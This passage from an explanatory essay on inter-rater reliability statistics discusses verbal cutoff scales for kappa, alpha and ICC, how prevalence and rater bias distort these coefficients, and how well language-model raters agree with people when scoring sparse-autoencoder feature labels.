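According to Artstein and Poesio, Carletta's proposals were "enormously influential", and researchers began to aim for .8 or, failing that, .67. A scheme with 13 categories for the moves in a conversation reached .83, and another with 42 categories reached .80. Researchers assumed both were reliable. *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, an early study of phrases such as "the house", credits Carletta with a range for tentative conclusions that starts at .68.

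Fixed cutoffs also made small differences between coefficients matter. Di Eugenio and Glass pointed out in 2004 that Cohen's kappa and the version Carletta had recommended can fall on opposite sides of .67 for the same data, and they advised researchers to report both. Artstein and Poesio consider this a minor problem in practice. They had to experiment a lot to construct an example in which the two coefficients straddle .80, and even then the difference was very small.

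Reidsma and Carletta had a more basic objection. By 2008, they wrote, computational linguists often treated 0.8 as "some kind of magical reliability cut-off", although they no longer used coded data the way Krippendorff had in mind. They mostly used the data to train programs to label new examples, rather than to correlate two coded variables.

To test whether 0.8 made sense for this purpose, Reidsma and Carletta ran a simulation with known correct labels. They generated 3,000 examples, each with one of five labels, and then corrupted the labels to imitate the mistakes of human coders. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted examples and tested it on the other 1,000 twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real study would, and once against the true ones. They repeated this for 200 levels of coder error, with kappas from 0 to 1, and for eight strengths of the relationship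 that the network had to learn.

When the coders' mistakes were random, the network could ignore them even at a very low kappa. It did better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was sometimes right where the coders were wrong. But when the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to do the same, so it matched the coder's mistakes and looked more accurate than it was. With a very strong underlying relationship, this inflated accuracy appeared only when kappa was below about 0.55. With a moderate or strong relationship, it appeared at kappa values that the field tolerated, and with a weak one it could appear even above 0.8.

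The exact turning points are specific to this simulation, which used five roughly equally common labels and one kind of bias. But it shows that a kappa of 0.8 can be too low for one data set while a much lower kappa can be harmless for another, depending on whether the disagreements form a pattern. Reidsma and Carletta advise researchers to look for such patterns instead of relying on a single overall value.

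### Six bands for two neurologists

The best-known scale in medicine comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Most of the article is about statistical tests for comparing raters, and the scale takes up a few lines in the middle.

Landis and Koch illustrated their tests with data that other researchers had published in 1953. Two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, had reviewed the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans. Each sorted the patients into four classes: certain, probable and possible multiple sclerosis, and a single class for doubtful, unlikely or definitely absent. They chose the same class for only 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients. The Winnipeg neurologist diagnosed the disease much more readily, classing 84 of the Winnipeg patients as certain cases,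 compared with 44 for the New Orleans neurologist.

To see where the disagreement lay, Landis and Koch calculated kappa four times, each time with a looser definition of agreement.

| What counts as agreement | Kappa, Winnipeg patients | Kappa, New Orleans patients |
|---|---|---|
| The same class | 0.208 | 0.297 |
| As above, or certain with probable | 0.328 | 0.332 |
| As above, or possible with doubtful | 0.408 | 0.386 |
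| As above, or probable with possible | 0.596 | 0.789 |

Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for values of kappa, so they labeled each range: "poor" below 0, "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. They gave no derivation. Apart from "poor", the bands divide the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal parts. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as "benchmarks" for discussing one specific example.

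They used the words only once more, at the end of their analysis, where they concluded that agreement was "moderate" to "substantial" only under the loosest definition, which counts two diagnoses as agreeing if they are no more than one class apart. By that definition, the neurologists agreed on 64 of the 69 New Orleans patients, which gives the 0.789 in the table. This was the agreement originally called "substantial", although the two doctors had chosen different classes for about half of those 64 patients.

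Landis and Koch's article sets no minimum for acceptable data, so a reader who takes "substantial" to mean "good enough" is adding their own judgement.

### Rival scales for kappa and the ICC

Other statisticians soon set different cutoffs or used different words. In a 1981 textbook, Fleiss called kappas below .40 poor, those from .40 to .75 fair to good, and those above .75 excellent.

Douglas Altman kept Landis and Koch's boundaries in his 1991 textbook on medical statistics but changed most of the words. Everything up to 0.20 became "poor", 0.61 to 0.80 became "good", and the top band became "very good". Bland prints the two scales side by side in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook. He prefers Altman's because "almost perfect" seems "too good to be true" for a kappa of 0.81. He also warns that both scales are only a guide and do not help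 much in interpreting a result clinically, since what counts as good agreement depends on how doctors will use the assessment.

For the ICC, many psychologists use a scale that Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994 for judging clinical tests. On this scale, which also applies to kappa, values below .40 are poor, .40 to .59 fair, .60 to .74 good, and .75 or more excellent. The cutoffs at .40 and .75 are the same as Fleiss's, and the one at .60 is close to Landis and Koch's boundary between "moderate" and "substantial".

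Koo and Li's 2016 guideline is stricter. They classified an ICC below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and anything higher as excellent. The lowest boundary, 0.5, is the cutoff van der Ben and colleagues adopted for feature labels. Koo and Li noted that there are no standard values for an acceptable ICC and offered these bands as a suggestion. They also recommended using at least 30 varied subjects and three raters, and judging reliability by the 95% confidence interval instead of the single estimate. Under that approach, a study with an ICC of 0.65 and an interval from 0.45 to 0.80 would have poor to good reliability.

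### Reading 0.65 on each scale

Suppose two raters sort passages into "active" and "silent" and their coefficient is 0.65. The verdict depends on which scale the researcher cites.

| Scale | Intended for | Range that includes 0.65 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff | Krippendorff's alpha | Below .667 | Too low even for tentative conclusions |
| Landis and Koch | Kappa | .61 to .80 | Substantial |
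| Altman | Kappa | .61 to .80 | Good |
| Fleiss | Kappa | .40 to .75 | Fair to good |
| Cicchetti | Kappa and ICC | .60 to .74 | Good |
| Koo and Li | ICC | .50 to .75 | Moderate |

The disagreement is just as wide at 0.76, the value in Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example. They considered it modest, but it would be excellent on Fleiss's and Cicchetti's scales, good on Altman's scale and on Koo and Li's, and substantial on Landis and Koch's.

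Most of the conflict between the scales must come from where people drew the lines and which words they chose, because the different coefficients they were designed for are closely related. Krippendorff's alpha and kappa are nearly equal for simple categories, as the example with 100 utterances showed, and Landis and Koch describe kappa as directly analogous to the ICC. Artstein and Poesio suggest that the medical bands resemble the conventions for correlation coefficients, where researchers generally find anything above 0.4 adequate. Krippendorff was asking whether data were safe to draw conclusions from, which is a more demanding question than how to describe the agreement between raters.

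A simple model in Bland's textbook gives a more concrete idea of what the numbers mean. It assumes that each rater independently gets each item right with probability q. If the two categories are equally common, his formula reduces to:

kappa = (2q − 1)²

A kappa of 0.65 then corresponds to raters who are right 90.3% of the time. Krippendorff's lower cutoff of .667 corresponds to 90.8%, and his .80 to 94.7%. So the difference between data he would reject and data he would accept for tentative conclusions can be half a percentage point of accuracy. (These figures change when one category is rarer than the other.)

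Such small differences are also hard to measure. Bland gives the example of 94 schoolchildren who were asked both in a questionnaire and in an interview whether they had ever smoked. The two sets of answers had a kappa of 0.801, just above Krippendorff's higher cutoff, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.93. The data are therefore compatible with anything from agreement that barely allows tentative conclusions to agreement that almost any methodologist would accept.

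### How caveats drop out in citation

Researchers still use both sets of numbers, and language models are now among the raters. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (2026) compares a model's classifications of child welfare records with those of human experts, and interprets kappa "following the Landis and Koch (1977) benchmarks". To guard against one known weakness of kappa, the study also reports a version adjusted for unequal categories. But its task is unrelated to the work of the two neurologists for whom Landis and Koch drew up the bands.

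Software manuals also repeat the cutoffs. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, part of the documentation for a program for coding texts, attributes three recommendations to the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's book: ideally aim for 1.000, do not accept data below .667, and in most cases treat .800 or more as reliable. These recommendations make .667 the minimum for accepting data but leave out the warning that data just above it support only tentative conclusions.

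In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) built an automated exam-marking system that breaks students' written answers into small ideas and has a language model check each answer for each idea. The model gives a 2 if the answer contains a direct paraphrase of the idea, a 1 for a partial paraphrase and a 0 for none. This closely resembles the 0-to-2 scale used for the purity score for feature labels.

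Kim and colleagues had seven annotators rate 50 pairs of answers and ideas in each of three subject areas to see whether people understood the task in the same way. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.72 for science, 0.70 for informational reading and 0.68 for literature. All three values lie between 0.667 and 0.8, which Kim and colleagues call "an acceptable range", citing the 2018 edition of Krippendorff's book. They then describe the values as "a good level of rater agreement", while acknowledging that the task could still be refined.

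In 1980, Krippendorff treated this range as grounds for tentative conclusions, and "good" began at .8. Kim and colleagues used both of his cutoffs but left out the word "tentative", and they do not discuss how much agreement their own use of the ratings requires. They judged the language models against the annotators' majority vote, so any unreliability in that vote also affects those comparisons.

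The result for literature may not clear even the lower cutoff, .667. Kim and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.672 to 0.680, which is just above the cutoff but very narrow for 50 items. Hayes and Krippendorff's interval, from 40 articles and five raters, was more than ten times as wide. Seven raters and a few more items should narrow the interval somewhat, but one half as wide as Hayes and Krippendorff's would still run from about 0.65 to 0.70, which includes .667.

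## Why the same coefficient value can mean different things

A fixed cutoff makes sense only if a coefficient of 0.70 means roughly the same thing in every study. But besides the raters' skill, a coefficient depends on how common each category is, how readily each rater uses it, how many categories there are and how much the items differ. In a small sample, chance can also change the estimate a lot.

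### Two raters who are right 95% of the time

Suppose two raters use a label to decide whether a feature is active on each of a set of texts. Each rater correctly identifies 95% of the texts on which the feature is active (a sensitivity of 95%) and 95% of the texts on which it is silent (a specificity of 95%). Their errors are independent.

The raters agree on a text if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. This holds for active and silent texts alike, so they agree on 90.5% of texts however common the active ones are. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) shows that observed agreement does not depend on prevalence if each rater's sensitivity equals their specificity.

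Kappa does depend on it. If half the texts are active, each rater calls half of them active. By chance, they would agree on 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 of the texts, so:

kappa = (0.905 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.81

If only 1% of the texts are active, each rater calls 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.059 of them active. Expected agreement is then 0.059² + 0.941² = 0.889, and:

kappa = (0.905 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889) = 0.14

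On Landis and Koch's scale, the same two raters go from "almost perfect" to "slight".

| Texts that are active | Texts each rater calls active | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 14% | 0.759 | 0.61 |
| 1% | 5.9% | 0.889 | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.903 | 0.02 |

Suppose two raters label 10,000 texts, of which 100 are active. Each rater correctly identifies 95 of the active texts but also calls 495 of the 9,900 silent texts active. Each therefore calls 590 texts active, mostly by mistake. Their mistakes are mostly on different texts, so they both call only about 115 texts active. When one rater calls a text active, the other agrees less than 20% of the time. The raters still agree on 90.5% of all texts, because they both call most of the texts silent.

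If sensitivity and specificity differ, observed agreement also changes with prevalence, and it can move in the opposite direction from kappa. For example, if two raters each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, their agreement rises from 83% to 98% as the prevalence falls from 50% to 1%, while their kappa falls from 0.65 to 0.35.

### Sparse features and balanced tests

Many SAE features are active on far fewer than 1% of texts. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, the average feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Fewer than one in 5,000 passages of 21 tokens would contain a token that activates the feature. At that rate, the two raters' kappa would be about 0.003.

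More accurate raters would raise kappa, but to reach .80 they have to be right about 99.75% of the time when 1% of the texts are active, compared with 94.7% when half are.

Researchers who score labels avoid the problem by choosing the test passages. Half of Paulo and colleagues' test passages were active, and kappa for raters like these is highest at that prevalence. In the beekeeping example, 4 of the 14 passages were active, and the two raters' expected kappa would be 0.78.

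A fixed mix of active and inactive texts makes features easier to compare, because a rare feature isn't penalised for being rare. But the resulting kappa applies only to that mix. As Bland warns, a sample with extra cases from a rare category gives a higher kappa than the population it came from. If half the texts are active and a rater is right about 95% of the texts they call active, that figure falls to 16% when only 1% of texts are active, even if the rater's error rates stay the same. Someone who wants to use a label to find active texts in ordinary writing needs the second figure.

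If a study reports sensitivity and specificity separately, a reader can work out kappa for any prevalence, as the table above does. This assumes that raters are as accurate on ordinary text as on the test passages, and that they still make mistakes independently. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) describes a common reason why mistakes are not independent. Many yes-or-no judgements divide a continuous quantity, such as how abnormal an X-ray looks, and all raters find cases near the dividing line hardest. Feature activations are continuous too, so raters may well struggle with the same weakly active passages.

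### Raters who draw the line in different places

Two raters can rank passages identically and still disagree about how much evidence is enough to call one active. Suppose both rank 100 passages in the same order, from the best fit with the label to the worst, but one calls the top 10 active and the other calls the top 30 active. They agree on 80 passages. Expected agreement is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or 0.41. If both had called only the top 10 active, kappa would be 1.

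Statisticians call this difference in base rates "bias." According to Banerjee and colleagues, some statisticians object that kappa combines bias with another kind of disagreement, in which the raters order the items differently. The review recommends that any study of agreement begin by checking how often each rater uses each category.

The highest possible kappa is also lower when two raters give a label at different rates. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, analysed the judgements of two veterinary eye specialists who had examined 60 dogs for an inherited defect. For the left eyes, one specialist gave a "yes" for breeding to 58 dogs and the other to 53. With those totals, kappa could not have been higher than 0.41. The actual value was 0.18.

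For the same amount of agreement, kappa is higher when the two raters' base rates differ. Suppose two raters agree that 40 passages are active and 30 are silent, and disagree about another 30. If each rater says "active" for half of those 30, kappa is 0.39. If one rater says "active" for all of them, kappa is 0.44, because raters who say "active" at such different rates would agree less often by chance. Scott's pi is 0.39 in both cases.

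Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They rarely agree, so their advice is hard to reproduce, but when they do agree, they are more likely to be right than two analysts who think alike. To measure whether other people could reproduce a coding, Artstein and Poesio therefore recommend pi or Krippendorff's alpha, which use the same guessing rates for all raters.

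### The same order or the same scores

Numerical ratings raise a similar problem. Suppose two raters score four labels as follows:

| Label | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The Pearson correlation is 1 because B's scores always differ from A's by the same amount. ICC(2,1), the form van der Ben and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, measures absolute agreement, meaning whether the raters give the same scores, so it counts that constant gap as error. Here the variance between labels is 0.0167 and the variance between raters is 0.02, so the ICC is 0.0167/(0.0167 + 0.02), or 0.45.

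A researcher who only wants to find the best labels can ignore the gap between the raters' scores, since both raters would choose the same labels. So can a researcher comparing two SAEs, as long as the same rater scores both. But with a score cutoff of 0.65, A would accept three of the four labels and B only one. Counting interpretable features therefore requires absolute agreement, and a high correlation between raters is not enough.

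### When the items are too similar

Raters can also give almost identical scores and have a very low correlation. If rater A gives four labels 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83, and rater B gives them 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, their scores never differ by more than 0.03, but the correlation is −1. The labels are so similar in quality that small errors can reverse their order.

Every coefficient that compares error with the differences between items depends on how much the items differ. Suppose a researcher takes the earlier example with an ICC of 0.75 and discards all the low-scoring labels, which reduces the between-feature variance from 0.03 to 0.005. The within-feature variance is still 0.01, so the ICC falls to 0.005/0.015, or 0.33, even though each score is as precise as before, with a typical error of 0.1. Adding some very bad labels would raise the ICC without making the scores any more precise.

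The prevalence effect is a special case of this. The full version of Bland's formula, for raters who are right with probability q and a category that makes up a share p of the items, is:

kappa = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²]

p(1 − p) is the variance of the true categories if we write them as 1 and 0. The formula therefore has the same structure as the ICC, with true variation on top and true variation plus error underneath. For raters who are right 95% of the time, the error term is always 0.059. The true variance is 0.25 when half the texts are active, but only 0.0099 when 1% are. In the second case, the texts are nearly all alike, so the same amount of error takes up most of the total.

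### How many categories there are

Merging or splitting categories can change kappa even if nobody changes a judgement. Suppose two raters grade 100 passages on the 0-to-2 scale used for purity scores. They agree on 80 passages, giving 50 a 0, 15 a 1 and 15 a 2. On the other 20, one rater gives a 1 and the other gives a 2, with each rater giving the higher score ten times.

Kappa is 0.68 with all three categories (0, 1 and 2). If the researcher merges 1 and 2 into "present", the raters agree on every passage and kappa is 1. If the researcher instead merges 0 and 1, so that only clear cases count as present, kappa is 0.47.

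Ordinary kappa counts grades of 1 and 2 as a complete disagreement, just like grades of 0 and 2. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives partial credit when the grades are close. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two grades, the three-category value rises from 0.68 to 0.85. Banerjee and colleagues point out that weighted kappa with these weights can be read as an ICC.

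The coefficient S is sensitive to categories that nobody uses. An observed agreement of 70% gives an S of 0.40 with two categories, 0.55 with three and 0.67 with ten, because S treats all categories as equally likely. Scott objected in 1955 that a researcher could therefore raise S by adding categories to the instructions. Kappa and pi avoid this problem by estimating guessing rates from the data, which also makes them depend on prevalence.

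### Whether a low kappa is a paradox

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. In an extreme example from Gwet, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. They both find it in 118 and disagree about the other seven. Their agreement is 94.4%, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which is slightly worse than chance.

Critics blame the way kappa and pi model chance agreement. Both calculate how often the raters would agree if they guessed on every item, using each category as often as they actually did. But raters may call most items positive because most of them are. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* calls the assumption that raters always guess unrealistic, and notes that kappa gives no credit for agreement that comes from this kind of expertise.

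Gwet's alternative is a coefficient called AC1. He assumes that raters know the answer for some items and toss a coin for the rest. If at least one rater tosses a coin, they agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the categories. With p as the average share of items that the raters call active, the estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 for a very uneven one. Half of that is the expected agreement:

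AC1 = (observed agreement − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − 2p(1 − p))

For the two raters who are right 95% of the time, AC1 is 0.81 when half the texts are active and 0.89 when 1% are. For the 125 people, it is 0.94.

Krippendorff denied that a coefficient near zero is paradoxical when raters agree on almost every case. Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, quotes his example of two doctors who use a test for a rare disease on the same 1,000 people. Each doctor finds one case, but not the same one. They agree about 998 people, yet kappa, pi and Krippendorff's alpha are all very slightly below zero. Krippendorff thought these values were right and called the test "totally unreliable", because the doctors had not agreed on a single case of the disease.

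Artstein and Poesio make the same argument more generally. Reliable raters can tell the categories apart, but when one category is very common, raters who can't do this can still agree on nearly everything. Reliability then depends on whether they agree on the rare category. If both raters use that category equally often, kappa is approximately the share of one rater's rare-category items that the other rater also labels as rare-category. In the example with 10,000 texts, this share is 115/590, or 0.195, and a small correction lowers it to the kappa of 0.14.

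Gwet disagreed. He replied that a measure of agreement should be high when raters agree strongly, and that how well a test detects a rare disease is a question for a different study. He added that if the example were reversed, so that each doctor found only one person without the disease, the coefficients would be just as low, although the doctors agreed about 998 sick people. But Artstein and Poesio's argument implies this result, because it applies to the rare category whether or not that is the category of interest. Here, the doctors have not shown that they can recognise a healthy person.

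AC1 also has a serious weakness. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, show that its expected agreement, 2p(1 − p), is also the probability that two unrelated raters with the same base rate disagree. Expected agreement therefore falls as the categories become more uneven, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of the items positive and agree on only 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. AC1 is 0.76 in this case, and kappa is −0.11.

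For sparse features, AC1 can rank guessers above skilled raters. Suppose two raters don't read the texts and call a random 1% of them active. They agree on 98% of the texts and get an AC1 of 0.98. The raters who read the texts and are right 95% of the time get only 0.89. Kappa ranks the two pairs correctly, at 0 for the guessers and 0.14 for the readers.

Gwet also argued that AC1 is less biased than its competitors, meaning closer on average to the true level of agreement. Vach and Gerke object that he defined the true level using the same assumptions from which he derived AC1, so the result is unsurprising. They also advise against applying Landis and Koch's words to AC1, because it is often much higher than kappa for the same data.

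Gwet and the earlier critics are right that a low kappa doesn't show that raters are careless or unskilled. The raters with a kappa of 0.14 are just as accurate as they were with a kappa of 0.81. But Krippendorff and Artstein and Poesio are right that the low kappa reflects a problem with the data. If someone collected the texts that one of these raters called active, 84% of them would be silent, and an AC1 of 0.89 would not reveal this.

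The two doctors are a less convincing case for Krippendorff, because each made only one positive diagnosis. With so few positive diagnoses, "totally unreliable" is too strong. It is safer to say that the study hardly tested whether doctors can recognise the disease. Krippendorff's own *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) treats low variation as a lack of information about reliability and proposes measures of that information to report alongside the coefficients.

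Reporting agreement separately for each category avoids much of the dispute. Kowalska and colleagues define positive agreement as 2a/(2a + b + c), where a is the number of items that both raters call positive and b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. Negative agreement replaces a with the number of items that both call negative. For the dogs' left eyes, the specialists agreed on 53 of 60, or 88%. Both said "yes" to breeding for 52 dogs and "no" for one, and they disagreed about seven.

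| Measure | Left eyes |
|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.86 |
| S | 0.77 |
| Kappa | 0.18 |
| Agreement on "yes" | 0.94 |
| Agreement on "no" | 0.22 |

The last two rows show that the specialists agreed about most of the dogs but hardly ever about which ones should not breed, which explains the other rows. The right eyes show that kappa can be high even when one category is rare. About 90% of these eyes also got a "yes", but both specialists said "no" for the same six dogs and disagreed about only one, so kappa was 0.91.

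For the rare feature, the two raters' agreement is 0.195 on "active" and 0.95 on "silent". When a feature is active in half the texts, both figures are 0.905.

### Sampling error and the verbal bands

Everything so far would be true even with unlimited data. Real studies also have sampling error. For kappa, Bland gives an approximate standard error, with n as the number of items:

standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (n × (1 − expected agreement)²)]

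Suppose the two raters judge 100 texts, half of them active, and get the expected kappa of 0.81. The standard error is √[0.905 × 0.095 / (100 × 0.5²)], or 0.059, so the 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) runs from 0.70 to 0.92. Landis and Koch's boundary between "substantial" and "almost perfect" and Krippendorff's .80 are both well inside that interval. With 400 texts, the interval would run from 0.75 to 0.87 and still contain both cutoffs.

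Confidence intervals from smaller samples can cover even more of the scale. To show the effect of prevalence, Kowalska and colleagues changed the left-eye data so that the two categories were about equally common, but kept the number of disagreements the same. Kappa rose from 0.18 to 0.77, but its 95% interval ran from 0.52 to 1, which includes values that Landis and Koch call moderate, substantial and almost perfect.

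Banerjee and colleagues report a rule from simulation studies that putting a confidence interval around weighted kappa requires at least 16 times the square of the number of categories, or 64 items for two categories and 144 for three. The fourteen passages in the beekeeping example fall far short, so a kappa from a single feature's test would mean very little. Researchers would have to pool passages from many features.

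Rare categories need much larger samples. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff recommended that each category appear often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If raters call half the texts active, 20 texts are enough. If they call 5.9% active, as in the example with a prevalence of 1%, they need more than 1,400. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing no active texts.

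In the chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, Gwet argues that researchers should not interpret a coefficient just by looking it up on a verbal scale. A value of 0.50 counts as moderate, but it is not significantly different from zero if it comes from two raters who sorted ten people into two categories. In his simulations, the usual method could produce a label of "excellent" agreement even when the ratings were random.

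Gwet's method calculates the probability that the true coefficient lies in each band, based on the estimate and its standard error. The researcher starts with the top band and works down, adding up the probabilities until the total exceeds 95%, then assigns the coefficient to the last band added.

For the 100 balanced texts, if the errors are normally distributed, the true kappa has about a 57% chance of being above 0.80 and a 43% chance of being between 0.60 and 0.80. Reaching 95% takes the top two bands together, so the agreement is rated "substantial", although a kappa of 0.81 on its own would be rated "almost perfect". The rebalanced eye data drop from "substantial" to "moderate" because the true value has only about a 90% chance of being above 0.60.

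This favors larger studies and makes it harder to get a good verdict by luck. It still depends on someone's choice of bands, and Gwet says users can change the 95% if they need to. It also accounts only for sampling error. For the feature that is active on 1% of texts, a larger sample would only make the verdict of "slight" more certain, however accurate the same raters were on a balanced test.

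## How far feature-label scores depend on the rater

The raters in the examples above had known error rates. With real feature labels, nobody knows in advance how much a score depends on the person or model that did the rating. A score depends on the rater if another rater, given the same label and passages, would have produced a different score.

### Severity, ordering and shared error

Raters can differ in severity, like the two in the earlier example who preferred the same labels but whose scores were always 0.20 apart. They can also rank the labels differently, so that one rater's best label may be another's worst.

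Finally, raters can all make the same mistake, such as thinking the honey cake recipe is about beekeeping. They all lose the same point, so comparing them with each other won't reveal the error.

How severely a rater scores mainly affects how many features clear a score cutoff, while differences in how raters rank the labels can change which SAE looks better. Errors that raters share can distort both results, and adding more raters who make the same errors does not help.

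Content analysts want any trained person who follows the written instructions to produce much the same data. A few people who work separately are a small sample of those who could have done the job, whereas repeated runs of a fixed language model all come from one rater. With its randomness switched off, the model should give nearly the same answers each time it rates the same passages, so a high Krippendorff's alpha between three such runs means about as much as a high alpha between three sets of ratings by one person.

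Calling a model rater interchangeable has to mean that another rater could replace it without changing the conclusion, and researchers have to say which other raters count. Newer models are the obvious substitutes if researchers want later studies to be comparable, but the substitutes have to be people if the claim is that people can understand the features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, treat human judgement as the gold standard and accept model raters only if their judgements correlate strongly with people's.

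### Whether people and models prefer the same features

Paulo and Belrose tested this with a task that uses no labels. The rater sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the feature, and the rater has to pick the fifth, the intruder, which activates only other features. Brackets mark the active tokens in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so the rater cannot identify the intruder from the brackets alone. A feature's score is the share of trials in which the rater picks correctly, and guessing would give 20%.

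The features came from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model. Paulo and Belrose were the human raters and did 10 to 20 puzzles for each of 56 features. Each model did 100 puzzles per feature. The table gives the correlations between the raters' scores.

| Rater | Correlation with human scores | Correlation with Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
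| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Llama 3.1 8B solved only 27% of the puzzles, so its scores contain little information about any feature. The other models ordered the features much as the human raters did. Claude's correlation with the human raters was 0.84, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.90 across 56 features.

Part of the remaining difference is due to chance. A person who can find a feature's intruder 65% of the time will score between about 40% and 90% over 15 puzzles. Given the spread of scores that Paulo and Belrose report, this variation would limit the correlation to roughly 0.93 even if Claude and the human raters had the same underlying success rates. The larger models' scores also correlate more with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores, partly because the models' scores are based on more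 puzzles.

To see how well people agree, two people rated a smaller set of 40 features, with only three to five puzzles each. Their scores correlated at 0.87, higher than the roughly 0.7 that chance variation should allow if each person had judged a separate set of four puzzles per feature. They probably judged the same puzzles, so an easy one raised both their scores. If so, the 0.87 measures agreement about particular puzzles more than about features. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's, so a study with only one of them would have given quite a different impression of Claude depending on which person it used.

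These results do not apply directly to label scores. On the 56 features, the human intruder scores correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and at only 0.50 with detection scores, both produced by a model using the labels. Fuzzing and detection scores differ from the intruder scores in task, rater and dependence on the label, so the lower correlations cannot be attributed to any one of these differences.

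### How a 97% match can go with a correlation of 0.74

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a new way to train SAEs, compared three human annotators with a model, GPT-5-mini, on a task that involves labels. For each of 30 features, each annotator read passages that activate the feature, wrote a description of it, and used that description to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. Each person made 450 predictions. GPT-5-mini made predictions for the same passages, using a description that a model had written.

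On average, the annotators and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer for 97.3% of the passages. But when Jin and colleagues turned the predictions into a score for each feature, the average correlation between the scores was only 0.74.

Both figures can be right because they describe different things. A mismatch rate of 2.7% is about 12 passages out of 450. When two raters disagree about a passage, one of them must be right and the other wrong, so each disagreement changes the gap between their scores for that feature by 1/15, or 0.067. Suppose the 12 disagreements fall on 12 different features, half in each direction. The variance of the gaps is then 12/30 × 0.067², or 0.0018. If both sets of scores have the same variance, the correlation is:

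r = 1 − variance of the gaps / (2 × variance of the scores)

If the standard deviation of scores between features is 0.06, which is less than one passage in 15, r is 1 − 0.0018/0.0072, or 0.75. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the same 12 disagreements would give an r of 0.96. The smaller standard deviation is plausible here because the average score for these kinds of SAE was about 0.92, so most features must have scored close to the maximum.

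The match rate is the better guide to whether GPT-5-mini can stand in for a person on a single passage, while the correlation matters more for picking out the best or worst features. The correlation ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the annotator. It also depends on which features the disagreements affect. The first annotator matched the model slightly more often than the third (97.8% against 97.6%) but had a lower correlation (0.74 against 0.86).

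Because the annotators wrote their own descriptions, these figures reflect differences in both labeling and rating. Jin and colleagues compare each annotator with the model but not with the other annotators, so it is unclear whether 0.74 is low compared with agreement between humans.

### What "no significant difference" can show

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) compared human raters with each other in *RouterInterp*. They studied labels for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has several parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Each label describes when the router picks a given expert. It summarises up to 45 SAE features, so it is usually longer and more varied than a label for one feature.

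Two people and a language model judged 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts, without seeing each other's answers. The two people agreed on 80.7% of the passages, with a kappa of 0.487. Agreement between people and the model was 85.7%, with a kappa of 0.602. Lasy and colleagues found no statistically significant difference and concluded that the model is a "reliable proxy" for human judgement.

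The absence of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, because small samples often fail to detect real differences. When Lasy and colleagues resampled their data, the two kappas had standard deviations of 0.165 and 0.150. Treating these as standard errors and the two comparisons as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of −0.32 to 0.55, so the model could agree with people much less or much more than they agree with each other. Bland's formula for kappa gives smaller standard errors, but the interval would still run from −0.11 to 0.34.

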